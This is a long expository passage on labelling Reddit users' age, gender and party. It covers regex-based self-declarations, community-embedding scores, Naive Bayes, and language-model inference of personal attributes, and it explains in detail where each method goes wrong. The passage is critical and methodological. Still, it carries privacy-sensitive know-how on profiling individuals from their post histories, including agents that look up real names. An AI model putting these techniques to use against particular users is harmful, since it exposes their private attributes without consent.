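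Party registration is a legal record in the US states that keep one. Party identification is the party a person feels they belong to. Ideology is what they believe, and membership of a partisan forum reflects where they post. A voter might register as a Republican to take part in a primary, call herself an independent, want low taxes and legal abortion, and comment in r/Conservative. A labeller could accurately record her as Republican, independent, mixed or conservative, depending on which of the four they were measuring.

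Labellers often merge party identification, party registration and ideology. Cinus and colleagues accepted both "I'm a democrat" and "I am a registered democrat", so their label covers identification and registration. Lee and colleagues relied on forum membership, labelling 1,000 users whose comments were well received in r/Conservative as Republican and 1,000 from r/democrats as Democratic. But r/Conservative is named after an ideology, while r/democrats is named after a party. Upvotes are decent evidence that a user fits in, but a British Conservative could fit in at r/Conservative without being a Republican.

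Even forums on the same side differ. *The Role of Partisan Culture in Mental Health Language Online* (2025) divided its "Republican" forums into ideological ones, such as r/prolife and r/progun, and electoral ones, such as r/romney and r/the_donald. Its list includes r/republicansforsanders, for Republicans who backed Bernie Sanders for the Democratic nomination.

Surveys handle this better by asking about party and ideology separately. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) offered five answers on party, from "Strongly Democrat" to "Strongly Republican", with "Independent/Undecided/Other" in the middle. Its Democratic respondents were consistently liberal on policy, but its Republican respondents were only weakly conservative, so "Republican" is a poor substitute for "conservative". Ideology may also need more than one scale. *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022) used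 the ideologies shown beside comments from 91,000 Reddit accounts, and placed these ideologies on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

A scheme with only Democrats and Republicans does the most harm to people who are neither. Suppose a forum has 300 Democrats, 250 Republicans, 250 American independents and 200 foreigners. A classifier labels every Democrat and Republican correctly, but it also labels 60% of the other 450 users Democrats and the rest Republicans. Of the 570 accounts it labels Democrats, 270 (47%) belong to people who are not Democrats. The classifier would still score 100% if it were tested only on declared partisans.

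Some researchers leave out people in the middle instead. *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen for Politicians, Journalists, and a Sample of Partisan Users on Twitter and Reddit* (2023) scored Reddit users by the political forums they commented in, and kept only those who scored above 0 (left) or below −1.2 (right). This is sensible for a study of partisans, and the title describes the sample as partisan. Excluding moderates would be misleading in a study of how divided Reddit is, because it makes any group look more divided.

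### When a user's declarations conflict

A user may declare themselves "M" in one post and "F" in another. Some such users are joking, writing fiction or quoting someone else, and some accounts belong to a couple. Deleting all users with conflicting declarations, as Cinus and colleagues did, removes these errors, but it also removes people who transitioned and, where the conflict is over party, people who switched. A study of political change based on the remaining users would therefore find that nobody changes party.

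A majority rule can be worse for the people concerned. Plepi and colleagues assigned a user a gender if at least 80% of the user's declarations stated it. If a transgender woman described herself as a man 16 times before she transitioned and as a woman four times since, the rule labels her male. One more declaration as a woman would remove that label, but she would need 64 in total to be labelled female.

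When a user's declarations conflict, their dates can help to explain why. One lasting change suggests that the person changed, while repeated switching suggests a shared account or fiction. The labeller can date each declaration and use the one that was current when the user wrote the post under study. However, a list of users whose declared gender changed once is in effect a list of people who are probably transgender. Unless the study is about such changes, the labeller should use the dates to choose a label, report how many users had conflicting declarations, and then delete the history.

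### Testing a scheme before using it

A labeller can test a set of categories before collecting any data by applying it by hand to a few invented people who are likely to be hard to classify. For gender, these might include a non-binary user who has said so, a transgender woman whose old posts present her as a man, and a woman who writes only about football. Two users born a year apart will test the age boundaries, and an independent, a Canadian and a former Republican will test the party labels. A couple who share an account will test the categories for all three traits.

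Each person will end up with a true label, a false label or no label. If the label is false, the labeller should add a category that fits or rename the label after what it measures, such as "active in r/Conservative" instead of "Republican". If neither works, the labeller should leave the person unlabelled.

Missing labels are acceptable if the result doesn't depend on them. The labeller can check this by giving the unlabelled users whichever labels would most weaken the result. Suppose moderators deleted comments by 90 of 450 women (20%), 45 of 450 men (10%) and 30 of 100 users of unknown gender. The evidence of bias against women would be weakest if those 30 were all men and the other 70 all women. The rates would then be 17% for women and 16% for men. Women would still have the higher rate, but the labeller could no longer say with confidence that it was twice the rate for men.

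## Labelling from self-declarations and community membership

Reddit users seldom give a name or a photograph, but the communities they comment in are public, and different communities attract different people. Researchers infer labels from these communities in two main ways. Waller and Anderson's method scores each community by comparing its commenters with those of other communities, and it works even if nobody has stated an age, gender or party. Cinus and colleagues' method starts with users who have stated one of these, and uses their activity to learn which communities are associated with each age, gender or party. Both methods can score almost every active user, but the score is weaker evidence about one person than it appears.

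### Placing communities by who comments in them

Waller and Anderson used the public comments of 34.7 million people from 2005 to 2018 and kept the 10,006 largest communities, which held 95% of all comments. They gave each community a position in a 150-dimensional space with word2vec, a program that normally places words with similar uses close together. Word2vec learns from pairs of a word and its context. They replaced the word with a community and the context with a user, so someone who commented ten times in r/golf supplied ten identical pairs. The program repeatedly moves each community closer to the users who comment there and away from users picked at random, until communities with similar commenters lie near each other.

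The program can place two communities close together even if they share no commenters. If r/trucks and r/golf have nobody in common but both share many users with r/AskMen, the program will tend to put them in the same region. The distance between two communities therefore reflects how similar their commenters are, as well as how many they share.

Waller and Anderson checked the space with 4,392 analogies. For example, the step from a university's forum to its city's forum should have the same length and direction as the step from another university's forum to the forum of its own city. Some of the other analogies were about sports teams. The correct community was the top answer in 72% of cases and among the top five in 96%.

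An axis is also a step between communities. For party, Waller and Anderson began with the step from r/democrats to r/Conservative. Any two forums differ in more than one way, so they searched about 100,000 pairs of neighbouring communities for nine more pairs whose steps pointed in nearly the same direction, such as the step from r/askhillarysupporters to r/AskTrumpSupporters. The party axis is the average of the ten steps. A community scores high if it resembles the ten communities at the Republican end more than the ten at the Democratic end. The score is a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average community. The left-leaning forum r/progressive scores −4.0.

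These scores agree with external information about the communities. For occupational forums such as r/pharmacy and r/Carpentry, the gender score has a correlation of 0.89 with the share of women in the occupation. University forums score much younger than the forums of their cities. The party score clearly separates communities that describe themselves as left-wing from those that describe themselves as right-wing. Its correlation with how cities voted in 2016 is only about 0.4, but the users of a city's Reddit forum are not representative of its voters.

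The party axis depends heavily on the communities chosen to define it. When Waller and Anderson rebuilt the gender axis from r/Daddit and r/Mommit, two parenting forums, the new scores correlated at 0.86 with the old ones, and a second age axis reached 0.90. But a party axis built from r/hillaryclinton and r/The_Donald reached only 0.55. Waller and Anderson explain that Trump's supporters behaved differently online from traditional Republicans, so the second axis measures something closer to support for Trump. Two labellers who chose different communities could follow the same procedure, both call the result "party", and disagree about many users.

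### From a community's score to a user's

A user's score is the average score of the communities they comment in, weighted by the number of comments. *Navigating Multidimensional Ideologies with Reddit's Political Compass* gives the formula z(u) = Σ N(u,s) z(s) / Σ N(u,s), where N(u,s) is the number of comments user u posted in community s and z(s) is the community's score.

With invented scores for the gender axis, on which positive numbers are feminine, copper_kettle's average might look like this.

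| Community | Score | Comments | Score × comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/SkincareAddiction | +2.0 | 6 | +12.0 |
| r/RedditForGrownups | 0.0 | 3 | 0.0 |
| An electric-car forum | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Total | | 10 | +10.5 |

The user's score is 10.5/10, or about +1.1, which leans feminine. If copper_kettle then posts 20 more comments in the electric-car forum during one evening's argument about charging times, the score falls to −0.65, which leans masculine, even though nothing else about the user has changed.

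The average also doesn't reflect how much evidence it is based on. One comment in a community that scores +1.1 gives the same result as a thousand comments there. When Waller and Anderson followed users' political scores from month to month, they left out anyone with fewer than ten comments in a month. Over the whole period, 47% of users commented in only one community. Each gets that community's score, so a man and a woman who comment only in r/AskWomen get the same gender score.

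Turning scores into labels requires a cut-off, and zero is a poor choice because it marks the average community rather than the boundary between men and women. When Cinus and colleagues tested the method on users who had stated their gender, its F1 was 0.38, lower than the 0.42 they got by giving everyone the most common label. The share of women calculated from its labels was wrong by 48 percentage points on average. About half of these users were women, so the method must have given almost everyone the same gender. It still ranked users better than chance, so a different cut-off would have produced much better labels.

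*Navigating Multidimensional Ideologies* avoids this problem by ranking users against each other. It labels the top quarter "old" and the bottom quarter "young", and treats the middle half as a reference group. This works for comparing people within a forum, but it always labels as many users "old" as "young", even if all of them are 19.

The scores also go out of date. Waller and Anderson gave each community one score for the whole period, so a forum whose membership changed has only an average score. Communities founded after 2018 have no score. For r/PoliticalCompass, a forum where people discuss the results of political self-tests, the scored communities covered only 57% of the 2020–2022 data, and about 5% of users could not be scored.

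Scores based on shared communities can also mislead researchers studying who talks to whom. In *Evidence of Demographic rather than Ideological Segregation in News Discussion on Reddit*, Monti, D'Ignazi and colleagues (2023) estimated the attributes of people who commented in r/news over five years and found that they were divided more by demographics than by ideology. They labelled users with Waller and Anderson's method, which gives similar age scores to two people who both spend their time in gaming forums. Those two may also reply to each other more often because they have games in common, so part of the apparent segregation by age could be due to shared interests. Labels from users' own statements would not have this problem.

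### Finding declarations with patterns

Cinus and colleagues collected such statements with regular expressions, search patterns that match any text of a given form, such as two digits followed by "M" or "F". They searched Reddit posts and comments from 2016 to 2020 for codes like "F27" next to a first-person word such as "I" or "my". For party, they searched for phrases such as "I'm a democrat" and "I am a registered republican", and excluded expressions with a negation. They then removed known bots and dropped the roughly 4% of users whose declarations were inconsistent. The February 2025 version of their study gives these totals:

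| Attribute | Declarations | Users | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 420,803 | 401,390 | 56% older, 44% younger |
| Gender | 424,330 | 403,428 | 51% male, 49% female |
| Party | 6,369 | 6,118 | 55% Democrat, 45% Republican |

Declarations of gender outnumber declarations of party by about 67 to 1. One likely reason is that people who ask for advice on Reddit customarily give their age and gender in a short code, but not their party. The party patterns above are also narrow, so they miss statements such as "I've voted Republican all my life".

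The 4% of users who were inconsistent includes only people who contradicted themselves, so it is not an estimate of how many declarations are false. The totals suggest that most users declared an attribute only once, and someone who lied once about their age would pass the check. Honest users can fail a strict version of it, because a birth year calculated from a stated age can be off by one year. A labeller who compares birth years should allow for that difference.

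Patterns also miss a large share of declarations. Cannon, Crouse and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$!!*, searched 1,966 popular posts from r/AmITheAsshole and the advice forum r/relationships for codes such as "(34F)", which are common in both forums. The search found an age and gender in 653 posts. When the team read the posts, they found that 1,518 stated the author's age, gender or both, so the search had missed more than half of the declarations.

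How much missed declarations matter depends on the task. Tigunova, Yates and colleagues (2020) note that explicit statements are hard to identify because people phrase them in so many ways. They chose patterns that rarely match by mistake and still labelled more than 300,000 Reddit users by age, gender, profession, hobby or family status. A researcher searching all of Reddit can miss most declarations and still find enough users. In a forum of 500 people, the same patterns might find only a few.

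Some users also declare an attribute in their flair, a tag that appears beside a username within one community. *Reddit FlairShare* (Hartmann, 2025) collects the comments of users who state their pronouns this way. A flair is easier to interpret than a sentence because it refers to the user, who chose to display it. But users change flairs, and some pick them as a joke. In r/PoliticalCompass, about 10% of the users who displayed an ideology between 2020 and 2022 displayed more than one.

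### What pattern matching gets wrong

A search pattern matches characters regardless of what the sentence means. "My (20M) roommate" describes a writer who is 20, while "my 20M roommate" describes the roommate. A rule that accepts any such code next to "my" will attribute both ages to the writer. This mistake is a particular risk in r/AmITheAsshole, where Cannon and colleagues found that posters routinely give the ages and genders of the people they write about, even when they leave out their own. The rule would also match "my 20M followers", where "M" means million.

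Jokes, quotations and other meanings of "republican" cause similar errors. "Yes, I'm a republican, that's why I have a Bernie Sanders tattoo" matches the party search. So does "My wife tells everyone I'm a republican", which has no negation to exclude it. A man who quotes his brother's dating profile, "I'm a registered democrat", is labelled a Democrat himself. An Irish user who writes "I'm a republican" probably wants a united Ireland, and an Australian probably wants to abolish the monarchy.

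In role play and fiction, the "I" isn't the author. A 50-year-old man may write a story whose narrator introduces herself as "I (16F)". People asking for advice may change their age or gender so that nobody they know recognizes them. Others pretend to belong to a party so that their criticism of it carries more weight, as in "I'm a democrat, but even I think this has gone too far". Even a careful reader often can't tell that such a statement is false.

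Dates are another source of error. If someone writes in 2019 about a quarrel from ten years earlier and calls himself "I (19M at the time)", a program that subtracts 19 from 2019 makes him ten years too young.

The labeller can estimate how often matches are wrong by reading a random sample of them. If 12 of 400 are wrong, the sample's error rate is 3%, and the rate among all matches is probably between about 2% and 5%. This check will catch statements about roommates and quotations of other people, but not convincing lies. Cinus and colleagues do not report such a check. It would even be practical to read every party declaration, since 6,369 of them at 20 seconds each would take one person about 35 hours.

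Misread declarations also affect the apparent accuracy of any method tested on them. Random errors make a classifier look slightly worse than it is. If 5% of the gender labels were wrong at random, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.83 would appear to have an AUC of about 0.80, because it would be penalised for disagreeing with the wrong labels. Errors with a pattern are more dangerous because the classifier can learn them. If women are often mislabelled as men because they write "my 25M boyfriend", the classifier may learn to label women who write about relationships as men.

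### How Naive Bayes turns comments into a probability

Cinus and colleagues used the declared labels to train a Naive Bayes classifier, which starts from the odds that a user belongs to a group and adjusts them for each comment. To train it, they calculated the share of women's comments and the share of men's comments posted in each community. If a community has 2% of women's comments and 1% of men's, each comment a user posts there doubles the odds that the user is a woman.

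For example, suppose that before looking at any comments, the labeller puts the odds that a user is a woman at 1 to 1. The user has posted three comments in a community where women comment at twice the rate of men, and one in a community where women comment at half the rate of men.

1. The three comments in the first community multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.
2. The comment in the second community multiplies them by ½, which leaves odds of 4 to 1.
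3. Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

The general formula is

odds(woman) = starting odds × Π [p(s | woman) / p(s | man)]^N(s)

where p(s | woman) is the share of women's comments that are in community s, N(s) is the number of comments the user posted there, and Π means that the terms for all communities are multiplied together. In training, the program adds one imaginary comment to each group's count for every community. Without this, a forum where no woman in the training data had ever commented would give p(s | woman) = 0, and a single comment there would make it impossible for a user to be a woman.

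A reader can check every step of this calculation, which is harder with 150-dimensional positions. Cinus and colleagues list the communities with the most weight. These include r/teenagers, r/Minecraft and r/dankmemes for birth year, and r/buildapc, a forum about building computers, for gender. If a user disputes a label, the labeller can show which communities produced it.

The method is "naive" because it treats each comment as independent evidence, which makes it overconfident. If the user posts ten comments in the first community and none elsewhere, the odds that the user is a woman become 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. But all ten comments may belong to one conversation about sunscreen. If two-thirds of the people who comment in that community are women, and women and men there post equally often, then the user has about a 67% chance of being a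 woman whether they post one comment or ten.

Related communities cause the same problem. People who comment in one skincare forum often comment in another, so the second forum adds little new information, yet the classifier counts it in full. One partial remedy is to count each community once per user, however many comments the user posts there. This removes the effect of a long conversation but doesn't correct for the overlap between similar forums.

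Cinus and colleagues instead calibrated the probabilities afterwards, so that about 70% of the users given a 70% probability of being women would be women. They used isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the share of users at that score who belong to the group, but never gives a higher raw score a lower probability. If 850 of 1,000 users with raw scores near 0.99 are women, those users get a probability of 0.85. The correction makes the probabilities more accurate but doesn't help the classifier tell women from men, because no two users swap places in the ranking.

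A corrected probability is also right only for a population with about the same share of women as the dataset. Women make up 49% of the users in this dataset, but Cannon and colleagues cite an estimate that men outnumber women on Reddit by about two to one. If that estimate is right, the starting odds in the example above should be 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 1. The same four comments then give odds of 2 to 1, and the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.67.

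### What the accuracy means for one user

Cinus and colleagues tested both methods on users whose declared labels they knew. Naive Bayes did better on every attribute. The last two columns of the table convert each AUC into the share of users that the best cut-off would label correctly. The conversion is rough and assumes two groups of equal size whose scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Attribute | AUC, Naive Bayes | AUC, Waller and Anderson's method | Correct labels, Naive Bayes | Correct labels, Waller and Anderson's method |
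|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.74 | 0.63 | about 67% | about 59% |
| Gender | 0.80 | 0.67 | about 72% | about 62% |
| Party | 0.71 | 0.67 | about 65% | about 62% |

An AUC of 0.80 means that the classifier ranks a random woman above a random man four times out of five, not that it labels four out of five users correctly. Among 100 users, about 28 would be given the wrong gender, compared with 50 with random guessing, and about 35 would be given the wrong party. This may be good enough to show that one forum has more women than another, but it is a poor basis for any decision about an individual user such as copper_kettle.

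The comparison somewhat favours Naive Bayes. It was trained on users who declare their attributes and tested on other such users, while Waller and Anderson's method used no declared labels. Cinus and colleagues acknowledge that this gives Naive Bayes an inherent advantage. They also trained it without declarations, by labelling users according to which of two sets of five communities they commented in more. For gender, one set represented men and the other women. Naive Bayes still did better than Waller and Anderson's method, but by a smaller margin. Its original lead therefore came partly from the classifier and partly from the declared labels.

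For party, with only about 6,000 declared users, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.72. Its small difference from Naive Bayes is within the margin of error. More elaborate versions of Naive Bayes brought little improvement on any attribute. The main limit seems to be how much a list of communities can reveal about a person.

Some researchers try to get round this by labelling only users with extreme scores. That leaves many people out and may not help much. When Cinus and colleagues restricted their test to users with more extreme scores, performance hardly changed over most of the range. An overconfident classifier gives many users extreme scores based on little evidence.

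### Using where people post instead of what they write

Both methods ignore the text of the comments, so they take little compute to run, even on billions of comments. Waller and Anderson argue that ignoring the text also makes them better at measuring who belongs to a community, since groups that talk alike may be socially different. Users can't avoid a label by watching their words, because someone who never mentions their age and writes in a neutral style still leaves a list of communities where they comment. Splitting their activity between several accounts would help them avoid one, and Waller and Anderson note that such "throwaway" accounts could distort their scores.

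This method counts a comment the same whatever it says. A Democrat who argues in r/Conservative every day looks like a Republican, and a father who asks r/AskWomen what to buy his daughter looks slightly more like a woman. Non-political communities can also have a political score. r/LesbianGamers has a party score of −2.2 because its members resemble those of left-wing forums, so a user who only discusses games there would get a left-wing label.

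Which users the labeller learns from also matters for party. Alkiek, Zhang and Jurgens (2022) examined political users on Reddit over 14 years, including those who declare an affiliation and those who only take part in political communities. They found that the usual methods of inferring party do not generalize, which indicates that these groups are different kinds of people. They also found that the methods are "imprecise at best for most users", whatever data they use. A classifier trained on people who write "I'm a republican" may therefore do worse than its reported AUC on people who comment in r/Conservative but never declare a party.

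A labeller can test the classifier on the kind of users the study is about. For a study of r/Conservative, the labeller might read the comment histories of 200 randomly chosen members and compare the party each history suggests with the classifier's label. Some of the 200 will give no sign of a party, and the labeller should report how many. The others will include some of the Democrats who came to argue, whom a reader can often recognize from a few comments.

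## Inference from ordinary posts by language models

People can often recognize a Democrat who has come to r/Conservative to argue, because they know how Democrats tend to talk. A large language model can do the same without learning from labelled users. Developers train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which is easier with some idea of who is writing. In the process, the model learns which words, places, habits and tastes tend to go together. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre.

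Staab and colleagues also tested whether such knowledge could replace a training set. They gave GPT-4 the census records of 1,000 immigrants in New York with one attribute missing. For example, it had to infer a person's sex from their occupation, income, working hours and a few other details. GPT-4 saw no labelled examples, but for sex, income and place of birth it nearly matched a classifier trained on about 100,000 records.

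### The first broad test on Reddit

For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues sampled 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, using only subreddits where people were likely to reveal something personal. They read every profile and recorded what they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, location, place of birth and relationship status. The reading took about 112 hours and produced 1,184 labels.

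They tested nine models on the 1,066 labels they were reasonably certain of. GPT-4 did best, matching 85.5% of them with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It matched about 98% of the labels for sex and 78% of those for age, where a guess within five years counted as correct. It cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers. Lermen and colleagues later paid $1 to $4 per profile for agents that search for the user's real name.

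These percentages measure agreement with careful readers, since nobody asked the users. They also exclude users whose posts gave the readers too little evidence. The readers were reasonably certain of the sex of 279 of the 520 users, but of the age of only 120. If GPT-4 matched 78% of those ages, that is about 94 users, or 18% of the sample. The test does not show how accurate GPT-4 would have been on the other 400, whose ages were probably harder to infer.

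GPT-4 also did well on 1,900 Twitter users whose gender labels came from a research competition. Given 100 tweets from each user, it classified 90.2% of the users correctly. The competition's best entry, a model built for the task, had reached 82.2%, although on different users.

A single post is much weaker evidence. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* found little sign that current models infer demographics from single posts any better than they would by always guessing the most common category. Some models also refuse to guess. In 2023, no company's models refused more than 11% of Staab and colleagues' requests. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini refused for 76–99% of posts, depending on the attribute, while Claude answered for at least 75%. The two studies worded their requests differently, so the rise in refusals may be smaller than it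 looks.

### Disclosure, deduction and stereotype

A model can get a label right by finding a fact the user has disclosed, by deducing it from clues, or by applying a stereotype. Staab and colleagues published invented examples modelled on their real data. In one, a PhD student mentions already having a master's degree, which discloses their level of education. In another, someone remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade. The model has to combine that date with the usual age of first-graders to deduce a birth year of about 1963. A third writer, who is Swiss, mentions having had to complete "RS" before university. RS is the Swiss army's recruit school, compulsory only for men, so the writer is almost certainly a man.

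A stereotype here means a belief about what members of a group usually do. Guessing from a question about sunscreen that copper_kettle is a woman relies on a stereotype. The belief may be true on average and still be wrong about many individuals.

Deductions and stereotypes differ in degree, and the odds from the Naive Bayes calculation measure the difference. Suppose men are 100 times as likely as women to mention having had to complete recruit school. One mention then turns even odds into odds of 100 to 1 that the writer is a man. If women are twice as likely as men to ask about sunscreen, a question about it turns even odds into odds of only 2 to 1 that the writer is a woman. A labeller who writes "woman" for everyone who asks will mislabel a third of them.

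Staab and colleagues rated how hard each Reddit label was to infer, from 1 to 5, and 872 of the 1,184 labels (74%) fell in the two easiest levels. They then used commercial software to delete explicit mentions of places, ages, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at the easiest level fell from 85% to 44%, so many of those labels had depended on explicit disclosures. At the hardest level it fell from 69% to 62%, but this test had 13 labels at that level, so the difference is a single label.

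### Inferring party from posts about other subjects

People seldom disclose their party, so a model that infers it usually has to rely on deductions and stereotypes. Lee and colleagues tested how well this works on two sites. Debate.org hosts debates between pairs of users, 3,511 of whom had stated in their profiles that they were Democrats or Republicans. On Reddit, the team used 1,992 of the people it had labelled by their popularity in r/democrats or r/Conservative. They collected up to 100 recent comments from each Reddit user, excluded comments from those two forums, and combined the user's comments in each remaining subreddit into one text.

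For every text, GPT-4o named a party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Its macro F1 from a single Reddit text was 0.62, or 0.61 for texts from non-political subreddits, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. F1 was about 0.5 for the least confident guesses and above 0.8 for the most confident. Labelling each user by a majority vote among only the most confident guesses raised F1 on non-political Reddit posts to 0.80.

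Suppose GPT-4o labels five of a user's texts Republican with a confidence of 1, and two Democratic with a confidence of 4. A vote among all seven texts classifies the user as a Republican, but a vote among only the most confident texts classifies the user as a Democrat. Dropping the other five loses little information, because guesses with such low confidence are hardly more accurate than chance.

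| GPT-4o's macro F1 | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text, any subject | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| One user, non-political posts | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| One user, political posts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Much of the gain came from using confidence rather than from classifying each text more accurately than older methods do. Lee and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on four-fifths of the data and compared all the methods on the remaining fifth. On non-political Reddit posts, GPT-4o with a simple majority vote had a per-user F1 of 0.64, against 0.62 for the best conventional classifier. Using confidence raised GPT-4o's F1 to 0.69. The team did not use confidence with the conventional classifiers, saying that they produce no confidence scores, but Naive Bayes and several of the others can report probabilities.

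The subject of a post made a large difference to how well it revealed the writer's party. On Debate.org, arguments about religion revealed party almost as well as arguments about politics (0.74 against 0.75). Science (0.70), health (0.69), economics and society were also among the more revealing subjects, while sports, music, fashion and movies revealed the least. The ranking of subjects was similar on both sites, and subjects tended to reveal more if their discussions resembled political discussions or attracted the same people.

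GPT-4o was most confident about texts containing words such as "tax", "abortion" and "climate", and also "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". It was least confident about texts with words like "penny", "foods" and "space". A word can be revealing even if both parties use it equally often, as with "abortion" on Debate.org, because they say different things about it. copper_kettle's ticket queue is therefore a better clue than most remarks about music, but an argument about religion would probably reveal more.

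### Limits of the party result

The "non-political" posts in this study contain a good deal of politics. GPT-4o sorted the subreddits by their descriptions, and only those it placed under politics counted as political. News forums, r/JoeRogan and r/Economics all counted as non-political. Lee and colleagues later trained a classifier to remove political-sounding texts and repeated the test on half of the users, with an F1 of 0.72. The classifier was fairly inaccurate on Reddit, so some political remarks probably remained.

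The Reddit labels also favour outspoken partisans, whose party is easy to recognize. To check the labels, five members of the team read 50 comments from the two partisan forums and guessed each writer's party. Their majority vote matched the forum for 92% of the comments. The check confirms that the comments sound partisan, but not that the writers would call themselves Democrats or Republicans.

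On Debate.org, where users had stated their party, F1 for non-political posts was only 0.69. Cinus and colleagues' Naive Bayes classifier would correctly label roughly 65% of self-declared partisans from their lists of communities. The sites and measures differ too much for a close comparison, but these results show no sign that reading the text gives a large advantage.

The samples were also split almost evenly between the parties, unlike most forums. Where one party is rare, GPT-4o could be wrong about most of the accounts it assigns to that party, as in the earlier example of a forum with 50 Republicans. Independents and foreigners would add errors, since the model had to choose one of the two parties.

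GPT-4o dates from 2024, and developers have released several generations of models since. The best of these would probably do better, but Lee and colleagues did not test them, and a newer model is not always better at judging who wrote a text.

### When a writer does not fit the pattern

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to the students who wrote them: a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old had written about hockey tickets.

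Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 and the much older GPT-4o got between 23% and 35%, about chance, yet their average confidence was between 73% and 88%. All six models did worse when they had to estimate the 17-year-old's age without a list of options. Claude Fable 5 came within three years in 26% of attempts, and the three weakest models never did.

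Three answers chosen to defy expectations show a weakness in relying on confidence, but they can't show how often such mistakes happen. Confidence may reflect how well a text fits a stereotype. If so, keeping only the most confident guesses can raise accuracy across a group while making the errors about its unusual members look more certain.

Zaman and Garimella found stereotyping in a much larger sample in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). They collected complete ChatGPT histories, with consent, from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had reported their age and gender. They removed messages that an AI filter flagged as stating attributes such as age, gender or family role, and had the language model Llama 3.3 infer age and gender from the rest.

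The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It got the gender of about 76% of users right, compared with the 66% it would have got by labelling everyone male. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age band. Its explanations often took technical subjects as a sign that a user was male, and contemporary interests as a sign that a user was young. A model's explanation is not a reliable account of how it reached an answer, but these explanations are consistent with its errors.

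### Tracing a label back to posts

A labeller can check an inference more easily if the system shows which posts led to it. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this in three steps.

1. GPT-4o reads each post separately and picks out details, such as a part-time job or a tight budget, and the connections between them. The system stores these as a network in which every detail points back to its post.
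2. For each attribute, the system retrieves the part of the network that seems relevant. For income, this might include the job and the budget.
3. GPT-4o infers a value and cites the details that support it, which the system traces to the original posts.

Khan and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks. SynthPAI consists of artificial Reddit-style discussions, and the system got 86.7% of 700 labels right across the eight attributes Staab and colleagues had used. PANDORA contains real Reddit histories, labelled from users' flairs. Khan and colleagues removed comments that directly stated an age or gender, leaving 93,591 comments by 208 users. On these, the system scored 84.6% overall, 80.8% for age and 88.5% for gender. The scoring was lenient, since an age range could count as correct if it contained the true age.

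The network did not make the labels more accurate. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on SynthPAI and 92.1% on PANDORA when given all of a user's posts at once, as Staab and colleagues had done with GPT-4. That simpler method failed on seven PANDORA users whose histories were too long, whereas GraphProfiler handled every user. GraphProfiler also reduces how much a labeller has to read, citing about 3% of the user's posts for a typical PANDORA label. Two readers on the research team judged that cited posts supported the label 85% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen posts.

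A post that the system cites may still not be the reason for its label. Khan and colleagues deleted the cited posts of 30 PANDORA users with correct labels and ran the system again. It still got 73% of the labels right, compared with 88% when they deleted the same number of random posts instead, so the cited posts did matter. But most labels stayed correct without them, because long histories repeat the same clues. Someone who tries to avoid a label by deleting or rewriting a few revealing posts will often fail.

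### What the benchmarks reward

A model can score well on SynthPAI partly by sharing GPT-4's stereotypes. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) created this dataset, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, because publishing real people's comments with personal labels would have raised legal and ethical problems. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles and described how a person with each profile would probably write. Language models then played these people in 103 discussions and were told to reflect their profiles strongly without stating the attributes. If GPT-4 associates blunt writing with 60-year-old plumbers, the invented plumber will write bluntly, and a model with the same association is more likely to guess his age.

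The team also kept a label only if a human reader had confirmed it from the comments and it matched the profile. This left 1,110 of a possible 2,400 labels (eight per profile). The rule ensures that every question has an answer that someone could find. It also removes people whose comments would mislead a reader, which isn't possible when labelling real users.

SynthPAI is still useful for comparing models. Yukhymenko and colleagues repeated Staab and colleagues' main experiments on it with 18 models and reached the same conclusions as on real data. Human readers could barely distinguish its comments from real ones. Neither finding shows that a model with 87% accuracy on SynthPAI would be right about 87% of real users.

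PANDORA is a better guide to that, because the labels come from the users and the most direct disclosures have been removed. But it still can't separate deductions from stereotypes. A filter that removes "I'm a woman" might leave "my pregnancy", which is nearly as conclusive, and a hundred comments about make-up, which are weaker evidence.

| Test | Source of the labels | What can earn a high score |
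|---|---|---|
| 520 Reddit profiles, 2012–2016 | Researchers who read the same posts | Disclosures, deductions and stereotypes the researchers share |
| SynthPAI | Profiles written by GPT-4 | Deductions and GPT-4's own stereotypes |
| PANDORA without direct disclosures | Users' flairs | Deductions and stereotypes that fit these users |
| 1,992 partisans on Reddit | Upvotes in a partisan forum | Political remarks elsewhere and stereotypes that fit strong partisans |

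Tests can also let a model rely on evidence other than the posts, such as names. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that models were about as accurate on suspended accounts as on active ones, and concluded that the models inferred gender mainly from people's names. That result would not carry over to an account called copper_kettle, which isn't a person's name.

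All of these tests give credit for a correct guess, however little evidence supports it. *DAIQ* (2025) instead gives models questions that contain no clue to who asked them, so the right response is to decline to guess. A labeller could add some histories without such clues to any test and measure how often the model answers "unknown".

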